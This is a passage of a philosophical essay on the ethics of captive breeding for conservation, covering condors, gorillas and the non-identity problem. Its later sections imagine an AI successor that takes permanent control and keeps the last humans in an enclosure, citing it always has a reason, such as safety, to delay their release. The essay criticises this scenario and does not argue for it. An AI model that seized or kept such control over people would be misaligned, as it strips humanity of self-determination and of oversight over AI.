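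*Tailoring Release Protocols to Individual Species and Sites* cites five global reviews of reintroductions that put success at anywhere from 11 to 62 per cent. The reviews include reintroductions of species that still had wild populations elsewhere. Much of the spread may come from how people define success, and project managers often judge their own projects. *Physiology in conservation translocations* reports that some projects described as successes had missed their stated aims.

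Even a sincere keeper who promises a later release may be unable to keep that promise. A breeding programme should be justifiable even if the release never happens.

### Jamieson's gorillas

In 1985, Jamieson asked whether, if mountain gorillas could survive only in zoos, a life in surroundings designed by people would be better for them than never existing. Forty years later, more than a thousand mountain gorillas live in the wild, where rangers guard them and vets treat some of their injuries. A zoo that had rounded them up in 1985 to prevent their extinction would have acted on a false prediction. Capture can therefore be a mistake, as waiting can be in a case like the condor's.

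Dale Jamieson's question still matters for animals that have no other future. He complained that confining a few gorillas to save the species sacrifices the animals to an abstraction. The lecture notes *Dale Jamieson, "Zoos Revisited"* give his reason. A species has no heart, lungs or experiences, so keeping it going can't be a kindness to it. People may have good reasons to want gorillas in the world, and a forest may depend on them. But if the programme is supposed to benefit gorillas, it has to benefit particular gorillas, and most of those have yet to be born.

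It is odd to ask whether life in a zoo is better for a gorilla than never being born, because a gorilla that is never born does not exist to miss out. Some philosophers conclude that no comparison is possible. We can still ask whether the gorilla's life would contain more good than bad for her. With companions, enough room and something to do, it probably would. The answer is less clear for a polar bear that paces for half the day. A breeder has a defence for creating an animal whose life would be good, but it is hard to see how the survival of a species could justify creating one whose life would be bad on balance.

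### The non-identity problem

A condor chick in a breeding centre exists because staff put two particular birds together in a particular year. Without the programme, she would not have existed at all, let alone lived more freely in the hills. So if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the programme made her worse off, and if it made nobody worse off, it is hard to say whom it wronged. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

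Derek Parfit gave the non-identity problem its best-known treatment in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now. We want to tell her to wait, for the child's sake, because she could give it a better start later. But a child conceived years later would come from a different egg and sperm and would be somebody else, so the child she has now could not have had the better start. Clare Palmer has applied the same reasoning to pedigree dogs, since a bulldog that struggles to breathe could not have been born as a healthier breed.

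The problem applies to less of what keepers do than it may appear to. It doesn't apply to AC-9, who was already flying over California when people caught him. For an animal bred in captivity, it applies only to what had to happen for that animal to exist. Once a chick has hatched, a larger aviary would make that same chick better off, and release might too. A keeper who could easily provide either and refuses can't reply that the chick owes him her life, just as parents can't excuse neglect that way.

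Parfit's answer was that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. When the same number of individuals will live either way, he thought it would be worse if those who lived had a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. This principle explains why the girl should wait, and why a zoo with room for 20 gorillas should choose the plan under which its gorillas would live best. It doesn't cover the choice between captive gorillas and none, because the numbers differ. Parfit looked for a principle that would cover such cases but never found one that satisfied him.

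Seana Shiffrin argues that you can harm someone without making her worse off overall. She imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto people he has no other way to reach. One bar breaks a man's arm, and the injured man keeps the gold. He may be better off on balance, but he can still complain, because nobody asked him and he was in no danger. He wouldn't have the same complaint if someone had broken his arm while pulling him out of a burning car.

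Her distinction separates two acts that are both called rescue. The biologists who caught the last wild condors were saving those birds from a likely death by poisoning, which is like pulling the man from the car. Breeding a new condor doesn't save that bird from anything, so the losses of captivity need another justification. The weakness of Shiffrin's view is that it seems to count against having any children, since every life includes some harm that the person never agreed to. She accepts that parents impose such a risk and thinks this is partly why they owe their children so much.

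Other replies appeal to rights or to the motives of those who create a life. Gregory Kavka imagined a rich man who pays a couple to conceive a child and hand it over as his slave. The couple would not otherwise have had a child, and the child's life is hard but worth living. Almost everyone thinks the couple and the rich man act wrongly. Kavka explained this by extending Kant's principle against treating people merely as a means to cover creating them merely as a means. One could also say that the child has a right not to be a slave, and that being glad to be alive does not cancel that right.

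A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that creating a child who will be a slave wrongs nobody. Their position is consistent, but it seems to me more reasonable to doubt the argument than to accept that conclusion.

These replies work better for people than for condors. If Cochrane is right that most animals have no intrinsic interest in liberty, a captive-bred condor with a good life may have no grounds for complaint, whereas a captive-bred person with a good life could have such grounds and could voice the complaint herself.

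### Refuge for people

Suppose an engineered disease was killing everyone, and an AI successor offered the last few thousand people sealed quarters where they would be safe. The argument from rescue would be very strong for them. They would already be alive, most would presumably want to stay alive, and unlike the condors, they could consent.

They would have reason to ask where the disease came from. According to the lecture notes, Jamieson calls captive animals refugees from a holocaust that humans unleashed, and says we therefore owe them the highest standard of treatment. If the AI had released the disease, or had built its factories where people grew their food, it should still rescue people. But the rescue would give it no authority over them, and it would owe them a replacement for what it had destroyed.

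The people in the sealed quarters might accept the AI's protection but decide not to have children there, and humanity would then end peacefully with them. A keeper whose only goal was to rescue people would let them make that decision, but one whose goal was to preserve the species would have to treat it as a problem.

Captives can be released only if they have somewhere to live and a keeper willing to release them. The Guam kingfisher's keepers want to return it, but it has no safe home. People kept by an AI might have a habitable world but a keeper that always had a reason to wait. Safety could easily be that reason. The condors died more often from lead as they became more independent, so a keeper that cared only about their safety would never have released them. An AI could argue year after year that people were safer in captivity, and it might be right, since free people have accidents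 and start wars.

Refuges for people have also outlasted their purpose without anyone planning it. Kenya opened the Dadaab camps in 1991 for people fleeing the civil war in Somalia. More than thirty years later, hundreds of thousands of people still lived there, including adults born in the camps. For most of that time, residents needed permission to leave. They stayed because Somalia remained dangerous and Kenya did not want them to settle elsewhere in the country.

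We should therefore judge temporary refuge and permanent keeping separately. Heavy restrictions can be reasonable in a lifeboat, or for five years in an epidemic, if they end when the danger does. A refuge would count as temporary only if people could check the conditions for release themselves, someone other than the keeper could declare those conditions met, and children were taught what they would need outside. Without these safeguards, people would be relying only on the keeper's present intention to release them.

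If captivity is permanent, the prospect of release can't justify it, and the keeper would have to defend life in captivity itself. The keeper could say that the children born there had lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed. Both claims might be true, but Kavka's slave child case shows why they would not be enough. In that case, a couple conceives a child in order to sell it into slavery, and this is wrong even though the child's life is worth living and the child would not otherwise have existed.

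### Surviving without a future

Some philosophers would count permanent captivity among the worst things that could happen to humanity, even if the captives lived well. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to destroy its potential for desirable development permanently and drastically. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates for good. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he counts both extinction and a dystopia that people can never escape.

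Their reasoning builds on a comparison by Parfit. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of people would be terrible, but Parfit thought one that killed everybody would be far worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and most of human history might still lie ahead. If extinction is so bad because that history would be lost, anything else that prevented that history would be nearly as bad. Ord says that if AI took control permanently, people might survive and, with luck, even have a decent future, but they would have given up control over it.

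Bostrom also estimates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. If humanity spread through the reachable universe, his conservative estimate is 10³⁴ years of human life, or about 10³² lives of the same length. If an AI confined people to Earth, as in the reserve imagined earlier, there could therefore be at most one ten-quadrillionth as many lives. If we simply add up good lives, this confinement would be almost exactly as bad as extinction.

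That conclusion is hard to believe, because it would mean that a billion years of music, friendship and discovery on one planet hardly counted. Someone can resist it by denying that we have a duty to create as many happy people as possible. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On his view, the lives that never begin on distant planets are no loss to anyone, and a modest human future could be very good. But his view also makes it hard to say what is bad about a painless extinction beyond the harm to those alive at the time.

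Another gap in the definitions is that they could include AI. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, and Ord says that "humanity" should cover any new moral agents we create. If the AI successors had rich and admirable lives, they might largely fulfill the potential that Bostrom and Ord care about while the remaining people lived in an enclosure and still had every complaint described in earlier sections.

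The people in the enclosure seem to be missing the ability to choose a different future, rather than the largest possible number of lives or the success of our successors. Suppose a free humanity decided to stay on Earth, live simply and leave the stars alone. Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe if it lasted for ever, because humanity would never have come near what it could achieve. It seems more like a reasonable choice, as long as each generation could reconsider. People confined to Earth by an AI might live in the same villages, but their grandchildren could not decide to build a ship and leave.
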